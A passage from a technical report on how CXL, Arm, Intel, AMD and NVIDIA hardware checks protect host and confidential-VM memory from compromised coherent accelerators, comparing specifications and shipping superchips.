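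HDM-DB needs extra rules because the device must keep two records for each line, its trust mark and the initiator's cache state. Suppose a processor core holds a changed copy of a confidential virtual machine's line, and the hypervisor sends an untrusted read for that line. The device refuses to return the data. If it updated its cache record as though the read had succeeded, it might lose track of the core's newer copy. The notice therefore forbids the device from downgrading its cache record after such a mismatch. The device must also recall all cached copies of a line before changing its mark, so that no cache holds data under the old mark.

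A device may either handle a mismatch itself or declare that the initiator has to clean up afterwards, for example by flushing caches in software. In the second case, the protection depends on software doing this each time.

The notice also allows directly attached accelerators to act as initiators. An accelerator could thus use an expander's memory on behalf of a confidential virtual machine, and would label its own requests as trusted. This adds the accelerator to the components that security depends on, because a compromised accelerator could apply that label to any request.

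TSP does not cover devices behind a CXL switch, direct transfers from one device to another, or memory that several hosts use simultaneously. Hosts may still divide one device's memory among themselves if each has its own part.

The notice also lists access by Type 1 and Type 2 devices to Type 3 memory as excluded, which is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of accelerators. This entry may be deleted text, since the notice is a marked-up revision of an older version and also lists HDM-DB as both included and excluded. Either way, the entry concerns a device's access to an expander's memory, not to memory attached to the host's processor.

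### No limit on CXL.cache requests

TSP protects a memory device's own memory through checks that the device makes when an initiator requests that memory. A malicious accelerator poses a threat in the opposite direction, because it can use CXL.cache to request the host's memory.

The 2024 notice defines trusted requests and replies only for CXL.mem. It adds no trusted version of RdCurr, RdOwn or any other CXL.cache request, and no field in which a device could show that it has permission to use an address. The address ranges in TSP's commands refer to the device's own memory and determine its encryption keys or trust marks. No TSP command lets the host give an accelerator a list of permitted host addresses.

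A future version of TSP might fully cover a Type 2 accelerator's own memory, which would protect that memory from a malicious hypervisor. But the accelerator could still send a CXL.cache request for the host address 0x12345000.

A compromised device can ignore the standard's rule that devices obtain host addresses through ATS, so the rule does not prevent this. The host has to impose any restriction, as it did with the Device Trust Level register in the Lübeck tests.

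### CXL 4.0 and encrypted traffic through switches

CXL 4.0, which the consortium released in November 2025, does not seem to add a new system of access control for CXL.cache. The CXL Consortium's *CXL 4.0 Specification Now Available* instead lists a doubling of the link speed to 128 gigatransfers per second, support for combining several ports, and better handling of memory faults. A summary this short could omit smaller security changes, such as the TSP corrections in the errata, but it would probably include a change that large.

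The CXL Consortium's *Link IDE Switch Passthrough* (2026), a notice to version 4.0 sponsored by an NVIDIA engineer, then made a more substantial security change. It covers switches, which TSP excludes. IDE for CXL.cache and CXL.mem works one link at a time, so a switch between the host and a device has to decrypt every flit and encrypt it again for the next link. A compromised switch could read or change all the data while it is decrypted. The 2021 webinar listed switches among the trusted components, but according to the notice, many confidential-computing designs do not trust them.

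With passthrough, the host and the device share the keys, and the switch forwards their encrypted flits without opening them:

1. After the links start up, software checks that the switch supports passthrough and connects the host's port to the device's port inside it.
2. Software restarts the links, so that the host and the device can negotiate directly how much data each is ready to receive.
3. Software sets up IDE at the host and the device, as if a single cable joined them.

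The switch still reads and replaces each flit's header and checksums, which IDE does not protect. It also routes CXL.io packets as usual, so the accelerator can exchange data with PCIe devices on the same switch.

The notice limits this to one CXL device for each host connection through the switch, although ordinary PCIe devices can share the switch. It excludes devices that divide their memory among several hosts, as well as the routing method CXL uses for large networks. Existing hosts and devices should work without changes, but the switch needs new hardware. For good performance, the notice strongly recommends that hosts and devices also support a new way of limiting traffic when the switch is congested. All support is optional, and the notice was last updated in March 2026, so products may take some time to appear.

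The one CXL device may be of any type, including an accelerator that uses CXL.cache. In passthrough, the switch forwards the accelerator's requests without decrypting them, which protects them from the switch but also prevents the switch from checking them. A switch that decrypts flits could in principle inspect the addresses and block a request for 0x12345000, but with passthrough any such check has to take place at the host.

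## Checking coherent devices at the host

To stop a compromised accelerator from reading the key at 0x12345000, the host must check the address in every request. Link encryption only confirms which device sent the request. Arm has published detailed rules for such checks, which have covered some coherent devices since December 2025. Intel's 2023 design for confidential virtual machines excludes coherent traffic instead. Both companies build on TDISP, the PCIe protocol through which a confidential virtual machine accepts a device.

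### Assigning a device with TDISP

Early confidential virtual machines could not let a device access their private memory. The virtual machine copied its data, encrypted, into a buffer it shared with the hypervisor, and the device worked from that buffer. Intel (2023) describes this copying as slow in the specification for TDX Connect, its version of direct device assignment, and notes that it rules out handing computation to a GPU that the virtual machine does not trust.

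TDISP lets the device access private memory directly. It assigns device interfaces, each of which is either a whole device or one of the virtual functions into which a device can divide itself. A trusted security manager on the host exchanges messages with a counterpart inside the device. On Arm systems the host's part is the Realm Management Monitor, a small piece of firmware that manages confidential virtual machines. Assigning the accelerator goes roughly as follows:

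1. The host's security manager authenticates the device over SPDM and sets up the encryption keys for the link.
2. The hypervisor configures the interface and asks the security manager to lock it. From then on, the device monitors its own configuration for changes.
3. The virtual machine obtains the device's certificates and measurements, along with a report on the locked interface. It can compare these with trusted values itself, but Mordaunt (2026), in *Confidential Computing on Arm*, notes that a third-party service typically does this.
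4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the security manager starts the interface. The device enters a state called RUN and can access the virtual machine's private memory.
5. If the device later detects a forbidden change, it enters an error state, and only a reset that clears its confidential data gets it out.

Intel divides the messages between the hypervisor and the virtual machine so that neither can complete the process alone. The hypervisor may lock or stop an interface, and the virtual machine may read the report and start the interface. A malicious hypervisor can therefore take a device away but cannot start one that the virtual machine has not accepted.

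A virtual machine accepts a device only for itself. If a device has several interfaces, several virtual machines may accept it, and they then depend on the device to keep their data separate.

Like SPDM on its own, TDISP does not limit the addresses that a running device sends.

### Granule protection checks

The Realm Management Extension (RME) is the hardware that supports Realms, Arm's confidential virtual machines. It divides physical memory into four address spaces. The Non-secure space holds the ordinary operating system, the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines. The Realm space holds the Realms, the Secure space holds the platform's older trusted services, and the Root space holds the firmware that controls the division.

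A granule is a page of 4, 16 or 64 KB. The granule protection table records which of the four spaces each granule belongs to, and only Root firmware can change it. Each memory request carries a tag for one of these spaces. If the tag does not match the table, the hardware aborts the request and reports a fault.

The table normally has two levels. According to Arm's guide to RME, a first-level entry typically covers 1 GB and can point to a second-level table, where each entry describes 16 granules. With 4 KB granules, a full second-level table therefore has

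1 GB / (16 × 4 KB) = 16,384 entries.

Processors and SMMUs can store results of these lookups in their TLBs, so most requests need no table walk.

The check applies to the physical address after any translation, so a device cannot avoid it by marking a request as translated. It also covers components that access memory without the usual translation stages.

Suppose the encryption key at 0x12345000 belongs to a Realm, and the compromised accelerator is assigned to an ordinary virtual machine. The accelerator's forged read carries the Non-secure tag, but the table lists the page as Realm memory, so the SMMU aborts the read. If the key instead belongs to another ordinary virtual machine, the tag matches the table and the read succeeds. Realms also share one address space, so an accelerator assigned to one Realm could read another's key.

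Memory can change spaces while the server runs, which is how a host creates and removes Realms. Caches store the tag with each line, so the Root firmware has to remove copies held under the old tag when a granule changes spaces. Software also has to erase a Realm's page before returning it to the Non-secure space.

### The device permission table

Arm added the device permission table to separate one Realm from another. The last of the four ATS settings in a stream table entry relies on this table, which links each granule to a virtual machine. Each entry in the device permission table can forbid device access, allow it for a particular virtual machine's devices, or allow it for all devices. It also controls whether devices can write to the granule.

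Suppose the accelerator now belongs to Realm 5 and the key to Realm 6.

1. The accelerator sends a translated read for 0x12345000, marked as Realm traffic.
2. The SMMU finds the accelerator's stream table entry, which contains the number 5.
3. It uses the upper bits of the address to find a first-level entry in the permission table. That entry may decide the matter for a whole block of memory, but here it points to a second-level table.
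4. The second-level entry contains the number 6.
5. The numbers differ, so the SMMU aborts the read and records an event.

A read of the accelerator's own buffer at 0x7A3C2040 would find the number 5 and go through.

The table also protects against a device that falsely acknowledges an invalidation. When the host moves the buffer's page to Realm 6, it updates the table entry and clears old copies of that entry from the SMMU. The accelerator may still have the old physical address but can no longer use it.

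Inside Realm 5, the protection is as weak as with split-stage ATS because the table's entries do not distinguish programs. The accelerator can reach every page the table lists for its Realm, including the guest kernel's pages.

Unlike split-stage ATS, this method gives the device real physical addresses, which it needs to keep a coherent cache. Arm also expects lower latency, though it gives no measurements. Walking the permission table takes at most two reads, compared with four for the second translation stage in the earlier example. The SMMU may store the permission when it answers the translation request, so even the first access may not need a walk.

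Arm requires the table for translated requests from interfaces assigned to Realms, with a few exceptions. For example, a device built into the chip can skip the table, but not the granule check, if the platform's trusted firmware has measured the device. The table is optional for devices that serve ordinary virtual machines. A cloud operator whose customers do not use Realms benefits only if the chip includes the optional version and the hypervisor maintains it.

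### Coherent Device Assignment

In version C.a of the *RME System Architecture*, Arm (2025) extended these checks to devices that take full part in the host's coherence protocol. Arm's definition of a coherent device includes CXL Type 1 and Type 2 devices, but "initial support includes CHI-based devices only". NVLink-C2C reportedly uses CHI, Arm's Coherent Hub Interface, but this does not show that any NVIDIA chip follows the new rules.

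#### How the host handles a request

A CXL.cache request contains nothing that identifies the device interface behind it. The CHI links in Arm's design carry two additional fields: a 16-bit requester identifier for the interface, and a security field that marks the request as Realm or Non-secure. When the accelerator asks for a line in host memory, the host does the following:

1. For a Realm request, the host's port checks that trusted firmware has locked the link's settings and, if the link has encryption, that the encryption is active.
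2. The port checks that the requester identifier is in the range assigned to this device.
3. The host performs the granule protection check.
4. For a Realm request, it also consults the device permission table.
5. On systems with a separate encryption key for each Realm, the SMMU selects the key, so the device cannot choose it.

If the accelerator belongs to Realm 5 and requests Realm 6's key, step 4 blocks the request. The accelerator could use the identifier of another of its own interfaces, but step 2 prevents it from using another device's. Switching identifiers therefore exposes only virtual machines that have accepted the device.

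The accelerator could also mark its request as Non-secure. The granule check would then block the request from every Realm but not from ordinary memory, because step 4 is optional for Non-secure requests. Arm's security guarantee explicitly allows an interface assigned to a Realm to access Non-secure memory. The design protects confidential virtual machines from the accelerator but leaves the hypervisor and ordinary customers exposed unless the host adds the optional check.

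#### Snoops and lost cache lines

Snoops need separate rules, because they travel from the host to the device and reveal which lines other processors are using. Arm forbids a coherent device outside the platform's trusted hardware to observe them for Secure, Realm or Root memory. A device assigned to a Realm is an exception, and the host may send it a snoop under any of these conditions:

- The host knows that the device has the line in its cache.
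- The device has permission to access the line.
- The line's encryption context is one that the device may use.
- The line is in Non-secure memory.

The chip's designer decides how to meet this rule. Arm has not yet defined a host table that links addresses to devices for this purpose, so the hardware that tracks cached lines has to be precise enough to avoid sending snoops to the wrong device. The last condition also means that a device may receive snoops for ordinary memory that it never cached. It could then watch other programs' accesses without holding the lines, which makes the untested spying technique from the Lübeck thesis more useful.

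A malicious device can also misuse its reply to a snoop. The reply contains data and may contain an encryption context's number. If the accelerator supplies Realm 6's number, the host could encrypt data of the attacker's choosing with Realm 6's key. An attacker with physical access to the memory chips could then look for matches between that encrypted data and the victim's. Arm requires the host to verify the number and suggests a table of permitted numbers, but again leaves the mechanism to the designer.

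The rules also cover a device that fails while it holds the only current copy of a line, as the accelerator did in the counter example. If the link stops being secure, the host's port must answer requests for that line with data marked as "poisoned", so that software does not continue with the old value. An interface in the error state must also poison any Realm data it returns.

Neither rule stops a working but malicious accelerator from falsely reporting that it does not hold a cache line. Arm accepts this risk only for Realms that trust the device. Those Realms also trust it to follow the coherence rules, and the system must protect all other Realms.

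#### CXL.cache and on-chip devices

Arm's document sets fewer requirements for CXL accelerators. Its rules for what a device must do with cached lines in each TDISP state do not apply to native Type 1 and Type 2 devices, and Arm leaves room for the CXL standard to define the rules for those devices.

On the host side, however, Arm requires all requests from coherent devices to undergo the granule protection check. If a CXL port is not subject to that check, CXL.cache must be disabled for the port, and the register that controls this must be inaccessible to the hypervisor. Once the port is enabled for confidential device assignment, ordinary software cannot change its Device Trust Level register.

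On a compliant Arm server, the FPGA from the Lübeck experiment therefore could not read a Realm's memory. It could probably still read the memory of the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines if CXL.cache were on. CXL.cache cannot mark a request as trusted, so its requests would presumably count as Non-secure, matching the table's entries for that memory.

When an accelerator sits on the same chip as the CPU, with no visible link, Arm lets the designer decide what counts as the port, but the same checks apply. Encryption is mandatory only for links that someone could physically reach. Coherent devices are exempt from the rules if the platform's attestation already includes them in its trusted hardware.

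The table shows what Arm's rules imply for a dishonest device that sends a physical address of its choice:

| Device | Memory of a Realm that has not accepted it | Memory of the hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe device serving an ordinary virtual machine, with full ATS | Granule check blocks it | Exposed, unless the host adds an optional check |
| PCIe device assigned to another Realm | Permission table blocks it | Exposed, unless the host adds an optional check |
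| CHI device assigned to another Realm | Permission table blocks it | Exposed, unless the host adds an optional check |
| CXL.cache device | Granule check blocks it, or CXL.cache is off | Exposed where CXL.cache is on, unless the chip has a further check |

Arm labels the document final, so chip designers can build to it, but a design that only appeared in December 2025 may take years to reach servers. Developers can already try the basic RME features in the QEMU emulator. Linaro, a company that develops software for Arm systems, added them in 2023–24.

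### The state of Linux support

Linux needs new code on both the host and the guest before anyone can use these features. The 16 patches in K.V's *coco/TSM*, from April 2026, cover the host. They let it pass device reports and measurements to a Realm, map the device's registers for the Realm, and move an interface into the RUN state.

K.V posted the fourth version as a request for comments, a label for code that is not yet ready to merge. The code is based on a beta version of Arm's firmware interface and depends on other patches for running Realms under Linux. In July 2026, a year after the first public version, Mordaunt said the work of adding device assignment to Linux was still under way.

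These patches concern the general TDISP procedure. *Extending Arm CCA Device Assignment to CXL Type-2 Accelerators* (Agrawal, 2026), a session proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, addresses the coherent case. CCA is Arm's overall confidential-computing architecture. The existing procedure protects the accelerator's CXL.io traffic, but a Realm also needs protection for the CPU's CXL.mem access to the accelerator's memory.

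Version 2.0 of the Realm Management Monitor's interface has some of the necessary parts. It can represent a device's secure channel as an object, and one type of channel is meant for coherent accelerators outside the CPU chip. Agrawal lists three problems as unsolved:

- **Registration:** how the host's software finds the range of addresses that the accelerator's memory occupies and registers it with the Realm Management Monitor.
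- **Attestation:** how the Realm verifies that range.
- **Ordering:** how to make sure that registration always happens, whichever of two setup steps Linux runs first, detecting the device or connecting its secure channel.

The attestation problem is the most serious for security. If a malicious hypervisor could give the Realm a false address range, the Realm might write secrets to memory outside the accelerator it had accepted.

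All three problems concern the CPU's access to the accelerator's memory. The proposal does not mention CXL.cache, so solving all three would still leave open how a Realm's accelerator should cache host memory.

### Intel's exclusions and memory marks

Intel's 2023 specification for TDX Connect does not support CXL Type 1 or Type 2 devices, the kind Arm later tried to check, because Intel considered the standards for them immature. Devices must not use CXL.cache or CXL.mem for trusted traffic, and Intel recommends falling back to CXL.io or plain PCIe. Trusted traffic also cannot use ATS. Intel wrote that its threat model would first require a secure form of ATS, in which translated requests could reach only the memory of virtual machines that had accepted the device.

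Under these rules, a confidential virtual machine uses a device through ordinary DMA, and the IOMMU translates and checks every request. The customer gets strong protection but loses the coherent link. Intel's website lists the latest version of the specification and a previous one, so newer hardware may have fewer restrictions.

Intel states that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, though in 2025 the company did not expect the host software and devices to be ready until later that year.

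#### Does the ownership mark stop a CXL.cache request?

A malicious device can still send untrusted CXL.cache requests when CXL.cache is excluded from trusted traffic. For protection against these requests, the confidential virtual machine depends on the processor's memory protections, which Intel (2026) describes in a paper on confidential computing. The paper does not discuss CXL or coherent devices, but some predictions can be drawn from it.

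The processor encrypts memory with several keys and puts the number of the key in the upper bits of the physical address. Some numbers are private to TDX. A write with a private number sets the ownership mark that TDX keeps for each line, and a write with a shared number clears it. The results depend on the type of access:

| Access with a shared key number to a private line | Immediate result | When the virtual machine next reads the line |
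|---|---|---|
| Read | A fixed pattern instead of the data | Its own data |
| Write of the full line | Succeeds, without a check of the mark | A fixed pattern marked as poisoned |
| Write of part of the line | New data, with zeros in the rest | A fixed pattern marked as poisoned |

If the processor treats a CXL.cache request like any other access with a shared key number, the device cannot read the virtual machine's data. It can destroy a line with ItoMWr, but the virtual machine would detect the damage. The Lübeck test on TDX was limited in scope, but its results are consistent with the first row.

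The paper leaves a gap that matters for devices. Ordinary software cannot use the private key numbers, because the processor treats those address bits as reserved outside TDX's protected mode. A device's request does not come from software running on the CPU. The address field of a CXL.cache request selects a 64-byte line with 46 bits, so it covers

46 + 6 = 52 bits of physical address,

which on a processor with 52-bit addresses includes the bits for the key number. A malicious device could thus try to request a private line under its private number. The host may well reject such a request, but Intel's paper does not describe a check for it, and the Lübeck thesis does not report trying it. The question is important because data in the processor's caches is unencrypted.

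The marks also do not protect against timing attacks. Intel prevents the cache from holding two versions of a line under different key numbers at once, but acknowledges that its method can create a more precise side channel, down to a single line. Intel's remedy is for programmers to write software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

#### Intel's checks on translated requests

Intel has since specified something close to Arm's device permission table. The April 2026 revision of its VT-d specification includes a host permission table with its own cache and invalidation command. The patent *Secure address translation services using a permission table* describes such a table, with an entry of access permissions for every physical page and every device context. The host blocks any operation that the entry does not allow.

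The VT-d specification describes the table between its rules for translation requests and its rules for translated requests. Both kinds of request belong to ATS, whose messages travel on CXL.io in CXL. It is therefore unclear whether an Intel processor would also check the table for a CXL.cache request.

An Intel patent by Kounavis, Koufaty and colleagues, *Secure address translation services using message authentication codes and invalidation tracking*, describes a different remedy. The device has to send an authentication code with each physical address to prove that the host issued the address. The host recomputes the code with a secret key and blocks the request if the codes don't match. It also keeps a list of invalidated addresses so that a device cannot continue to use an old one.

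This would save the host from storing permissions for every page, but it fits CXL.cache poorly. A CXL 1.1 request has only 14 unassigned bits. If the code used all of them, a random guess would be right once in

2¹⁴ = 16,384 attempts,

and a device that can send millions of requests per second would soon succeed, unless the host cut it off after a few wrong codes. A longer code would require a larger message.

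### AMD's reverse map table

SEV-TIO is AMD's counterpart to TDX Connect. AMD's confidential virtual machines rely on a reverse map table, which records the owner of each physical page. The patent *Controlling access by IO devices to pages in a memory* (Raval, 2019) describes an IOMMU that uses a table of the same name to confirm that a translation is correct and that the device may access the page.

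That check applies to the physical page, so in principle it could also cover an address that a device made up. In practice, this depends on whether the request passes through the IOMMU at all. The best available evidence about AMD's processors is still Lucero's remark that CXL.cache requests lack a comparable check, although Lucero was speaking about the industry as a whole.

The position of the three companies is therefore uneven:

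| Mechanism | Covers CXL.cache requests? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's granule protection check | Yes, or CXL.cache must be off | Final specification; basic RME emulated in QEMU |
| Arm's device permission table | Not required | Final specification |
| Arm's Coherent Device Assignment | Not yet; CHI devices only | Final specification |
| Intel TDX Connect, 2023 version | Excludes them from trusted traffic | In Xeon 6 processors |
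| Intel's host permission table | Unclear | Specified |
| AMD's reverse map table in the IOMMU | Probably not | Described in a patent |

### Border Control

Before CXL existed, *Border Control: Sandboxing Accelerators* (Olson, Power, Hill and Wood, 2015) proposed checking an accelerator's requests at the host's edge. The paper assumed an untrusted accelerator that keeps its own translations and caches data by physical address, as with CXL.cache.

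In their design, the host keeps a table for each accelerator with two bits for every physical page, one for reading and one for writing. When the IOMMU answers a translation request, it also sets the bits for that page. Every later request from the accelerator, including the return of a modified cache line, goes through a checker that looks up the bits and blocks the request if the permission is missing. A small cache holds recently used parts of the table.

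Two bits for a 4 KB page take up

2 / (4,096 × 8) ≈ 0.006%

of memory, or about 30 MB for the 480 GB of a Grace CPU. In simulations with a demanding GPU, the checks slowed programs by 0.15% on average.

Border Control restricts the accelerator more tightly than Arm's device permission table. An accelerator can use a page only after the host has translated an address in it for that accelerator, so it cannot reach a guest kernel's pages even within the same virtual machine. However, when several processes use the accelerator at once, it has all of their permissions combined. Withdrawing a permission also takes extra work, because the accelerator must first return its modified cache lines, which the checker would block afterwards.

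The method would suit CXL.cache, since the host needs only the address and type of each request and the link it arrived on. However, it has only been tested in simulation, and the simulated machine predates CXL. The slowdown on a current server could be larger, especially if an accelerator reads scattered lines across hundreds of gigabytes and the table's cache often misses.

### Capabilities for CXL

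In *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?*, Stark, Markettos and Moore of the University of Cambridge proposed a more radical change. They argue that CXL assumes hosts and devices are trustworthy, and that its protection is too coarse when they are not. Their main concern is memory that several hosts and accelerators share. In CXL 3.0, each participant can access only eight regions of a large shared memory device, and the smallest block that an operator can hide within a region is 64 MB.

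One proposal is to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that give the holder access to a resource. The holder can derive a weaker token from its own and pass it on. Cambridge's CHERI project already builds capabilities into processors, where they replace ordinary pointers and can limit a program to a few tens of bytes of memory.

CHERI relies on trusted hardware to prevent forgery, which does not help with a malicious device. For that case, Stark and colleagues point to macaroons, a type of token designed for the web. Applied to the accelerator's buffer, a macaroon might work like this:

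1. The host creates a token for the buffer and computes a signature from the token's text and a secret key.
2. The accelerator wants to let a network card read the first page only. It adds that restriction to the token, and computes a new signature from the restriction and the old signature.
3. It gives the card the new token without the old signature.
4. When the card presents the token, the host repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks the result.

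The card cannot remove the restriction because it would need the old signature, which it cannot calculate from the new one. The host can cancel the token and everything derived from it by discarding the secret key.

Stark and colleagues have not built or simulated a version for CXL, so their assessment of its drawbacks still rests on argument. They expect that the text format used on the web would waste space, and they say that withdrawing permissions is difficult for several kinds of capability.

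For the narrower problem of protecting one host's memory from a few devices, they consider a central table of permissions more suitable, which is close to what Border Control and Arm's permission table provide. Tokens would also have the same problem as Intel's authentication codes if each CXL.cache request had to include one, because the request is 79 bits long and a token with a secure signature would be several times that size.

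## What protection AI superchips ship with

NVIDIA's superchips have Arm-compatible CPUs, so Arm's host-side checks are the ones that could protect their memory from a compromised GPU. Grace, the CPU in GH200 and GB200, does not support Arm's confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA has announced support for them in Vera, the CPU in Vera Rubin, and scheduled production shipments of that platform for fall 2026. The confidential computing that NVIDIA documented for earlier GPUs runs on servers with Intel or AMD processors, and its method of moving data rules out coherent access.

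### Encrypted staging buffers

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs connected by PCIe have a confidential mode that relies on the same encrypted copying as early confidential virtual machines. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues class the H100 among those with controls on the accelerator itself. The GPU protects its own memory, and Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP protects the virtual machine.

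Data crosses between the two through a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. Suppose a program in the virtual machine sends a prompt to the GPU:

1. The GPU driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the prompt and writes the result to a buffer in shared memory. The hypervisor can read the buffer but not decrypt it.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
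3. The GPU decrypts the data and stores it in its own memory, which it closes to the host.
4. The answer returns the same way, in the opposite direction.

NVIDIA (2025) listed two forms of this mode in its August release notes for Trusted Computing Solutions. One assigns a single GPU to each confidential virtual machine and works with Hopper GPUs, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000. The other, Protected PCIe, assigns eight Hopper GPUs and their four NVLink switches to one virtual machine, and traffic between those GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted.

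Each of the H100's virtual copy engines has a limited supply of 96-bit starting values for encryption, and transfers fail once they run out. Changing the key solves this, but Protected PCIe cannot change keys while the virtual machine is running, so the operator has to restart it. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with administrator access to the host could record the encrypted traffic and try to break a key that stays in use too long.

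In confidential mode, programs also cannot register their CPU memory for direct use by the GPU, and network cards cannot write straight into GPU memory through GPUDirect RDMA. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, operators cannot combine the mode with MIG or vGPU either. This prevents the sharing that made the PAGE404 attacks possible, but it means each customer needs at least one whole GPU.

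### Why staging conflicts with coherence

On Grace Hopper, a GPU thread reads a cache line directly from CPU memory and needs data it can use. The program doesn't call the driver for this read, so nothing encrypts the line as it leaves CPU memory. The CPU would have to block the read if the line were in a confidential virtual machine's private memory, and the thread would receive encrypted data if the line were in the staging buffer.

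Staging also brings back the separate copies of non-coherent PCIe, and software would have to encrypt and transfer shared data after every change.

The extra copying would hurt most where superchips are most useful. C2CServe leaves a model's weights in CPU memory and lets the GPU read them there. For 140 GB of weights, a direct read at the link's limit of 450 GB/s takes

140 / 450 ≈ 0.31 seconds.

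With staging, the CPU would read the weights, write an encrypted copy, and then supply that copy to the GPU. If caches absorbed none of this, Grace's memory would have to move the data three times. At its maximum of 500 GB/s, that would take

3 × 140 / 500 = 0.84 seconds,

even if the encryption itself took no time. Grace has no confidential virtual machines, so this is a hypothetical comparison, but it shows why NVIDIA would want to get rid of the buffer.

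The staging buffer does have one security advantage. Within the virtual machine, the GPU needs access only to the encrypted data placed in the buffer, so a compromised GPU could misuse that data but could not access the rest of the virtual machine's private memory. A design without staging buffers loses this separation and has to rely on the host's checks instead.

### Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell

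Kyle Aubrey, a technical marketing director at NVIDIA, lists confidential computing as "NA" for the Grace CPU and "Supported" for the Vera CPU in an article on the Rubin platform that the company updated in March 2026. Tom's Hardware also reports that Vera, unlike Grace, includes Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture and the Realm Management Extension. Without that extension, a CPU cannot create Realms or perform granule protection checks.

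On GH200, the hypervisor can therefore read everything a customer keeps in CPU memory. The Hopper GPU could in principle still protect its own memory, and Wang and colleagues' survey lists Arm among the host processors for the H100. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list only Intel and AMD hosts. On a superchip, confidential mode would also have to block the CPU's coherent access to GPU memory, and that access is one of the product's selling points.

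NVIDIA's GH200 white paper recommends adding BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors that the host's software cannot control, to separate customers. BlueField can keep customers' network and storage traffic apart even when each customer has a whole server without a hypervisor. However, it connects over PCIe, so it cannot monitor the GPU's requests over NVLink-C2C.

The evidence on Grace Blackwell conflicts. GB200 and GB300 use the same Grace CPU, but Supermicro's *Secure AI* markets the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs, with NVIDIA Confidential Computing. The smaller GB10 in the DGX Spark desktop has no such support, according to *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. When a user asked whether this applied to all Grace Blackwell chips, including GB200, the reply was that it applies only to GB10.

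One explanation that fits all of this is that the Blackwell GPU can protect its own memory but Grace cannot protect a virtual machine. Weights and prompts would then be safe from the host once on the GPU, but exposed while in CPU memory, where superchips are designed to keep much of their data. Supermicro's page also covers an eight-GPU system with conventional host processors, so its claims about confidential virtual machines may be based on that system.

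NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for running confidential containers under Kubernetes, does not support the more generous reading. It includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000, with AMD or Intel processors, but no superchip. The list is undated, but the version number of the software it requires suggests March 2026 or later. A customer who needs confidential computing on GB200 should ask which configuration the seller supports and what evidence the CPU can supply.

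### What NVIDIA announced for Vera Rubin

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, at CES in January 2026. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, which closely follows an NVIDIA white paper, gives the most detailed account of the CPU's security. Vera supports Arm's Realms, as well as Arm's rules for assigning devices to Realms and the extension of those rules to coherent devices. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key.

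NVIDIA describes Vera as the first confidential-computing CPU to use TDISP with coherent devices such as GPUs. A Realm that accepts the GPU can let it read private memory directly, without staging buffers. If Vera works as described, customers no longer have to choose between confidential computing and coherent access.

Vera supports the coherent rules, which require the device permission table. On a compliant host, the table prevents a compromised Rubin GPU from accessing any Realm that hasn't accepted the GPU.

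Arm makes the permission check optional for the memory of ordinary virtual machines, and NVIDIA doesn't say in its announcement whether Vera performs it there. An operator who runs Vera Rubin without Realms may therefore get no more protection from a compromised GPU than on GH200. This setup would be common if customers decide they don't need confidential computing or find that their software isn't ready for it.

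#### Encrypted links

Aubrey lists encryption for each of the main connections: NVLink-C2C between CPU and GPU and between CPUs, NVLink between GPUs, and PCIe links to devices, which use IDE. VentureBeat describes this as encryption of "every bus". This goes well beyond Protected PCIe on Hopper, which left NVLink unencrypted.

Vera also has CXL 3.1 ports for memory expanders. GamesBeat reports that encryption on the CPU's side "provides a path" to protecting data in the expanders, which corresponds to TSP's option of encryption by the host. The wording suggests that customers should not yet rely on this protection. Type 3 is the only device type GamesBeat mentions, so its account does not show whether an accelerator could use CXL.cache on these ports.

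NVIDIA presents the whole rack as a single trusted environment. This suits a customer whose model needs all 72 GPUs, but it also puts a great deal of memory behind one boundary. With the maximum of 1.5 TB per CPU, the rack's CPU memory alone comes to

36 × 1.5 TB = 54 TB.

A GPU that becomes malicious after the customer has accepted the rack is already inside that boundary. How much it could reach would depend on how NVIDIA divides access within the rack, which the announcements do not describe.

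#### Availability

On 31 May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) said that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production and that shipments would start in the fall. The same press release lists 11 cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, that are adopting NVIDIA Confidential Computing, but does not specify on which hardware. Since NVIDIA Confidential Computing also covers Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the list does not show that any of these providers offers confidential virtual machines on Vera Rubin. NVIDIA adds that many of the features in the release are still in development and will be offered "on a when-and-if-available basis".

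The hardware may also be ready before the software, because Linux support for assigning devices to Realms was still unfinished in July 2026. NVIDIA can ship its own modified kernel in the meantime, as it has done for other Grace features, but customers would then depend on code that the Linux community has not yet accepted.

### What attestation covers

In confidential mode, the customer should check the hardware before sending it secrets. On a PCIe system, this requires two sets of evidence, one from the Intel or AMD processor and one from the GPU.

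The Hopper and Blackwell driver does not require this check. According to the August 2025 release notes, the driver accepts no work until a flag called GPU-Ready is set, but the user can set it by hand instead of leaving it to NVIDIA's attestation software. In the mode meant for developers' tools, the flag is on from the start. A GPU in that mode will fail attestation, so a customer who skips the check may unknowingly send secrets to a GPU that is open to debugging.

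Aubrey describes broader coverage for Vera Rubin. A customer can verify that the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload match reference measurements, and so no longer has to rely on the cloud provider's account of what is in the rack. NVIDIA runs a cloud service for this verification and also supports sites that are cut off from the internet.

Customers still have to trust NVIDIA, because it makes the chips and supplies the reference values. It is also unclear from Aubrey's list whether the evidence shows that link encryption and the host's address checks are switched on. For a customer worried about a compromised GPU, those settings matter as much as the firmware version.

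The May press release goes further, saying that attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof". Attestation cannot ensure this, because an attack like GPUBreach leaves the measured firmware unchanged. Repeating attestation regularly, as NVIDIA advises, detects only changes that the measurements cover.

### The cost in speed

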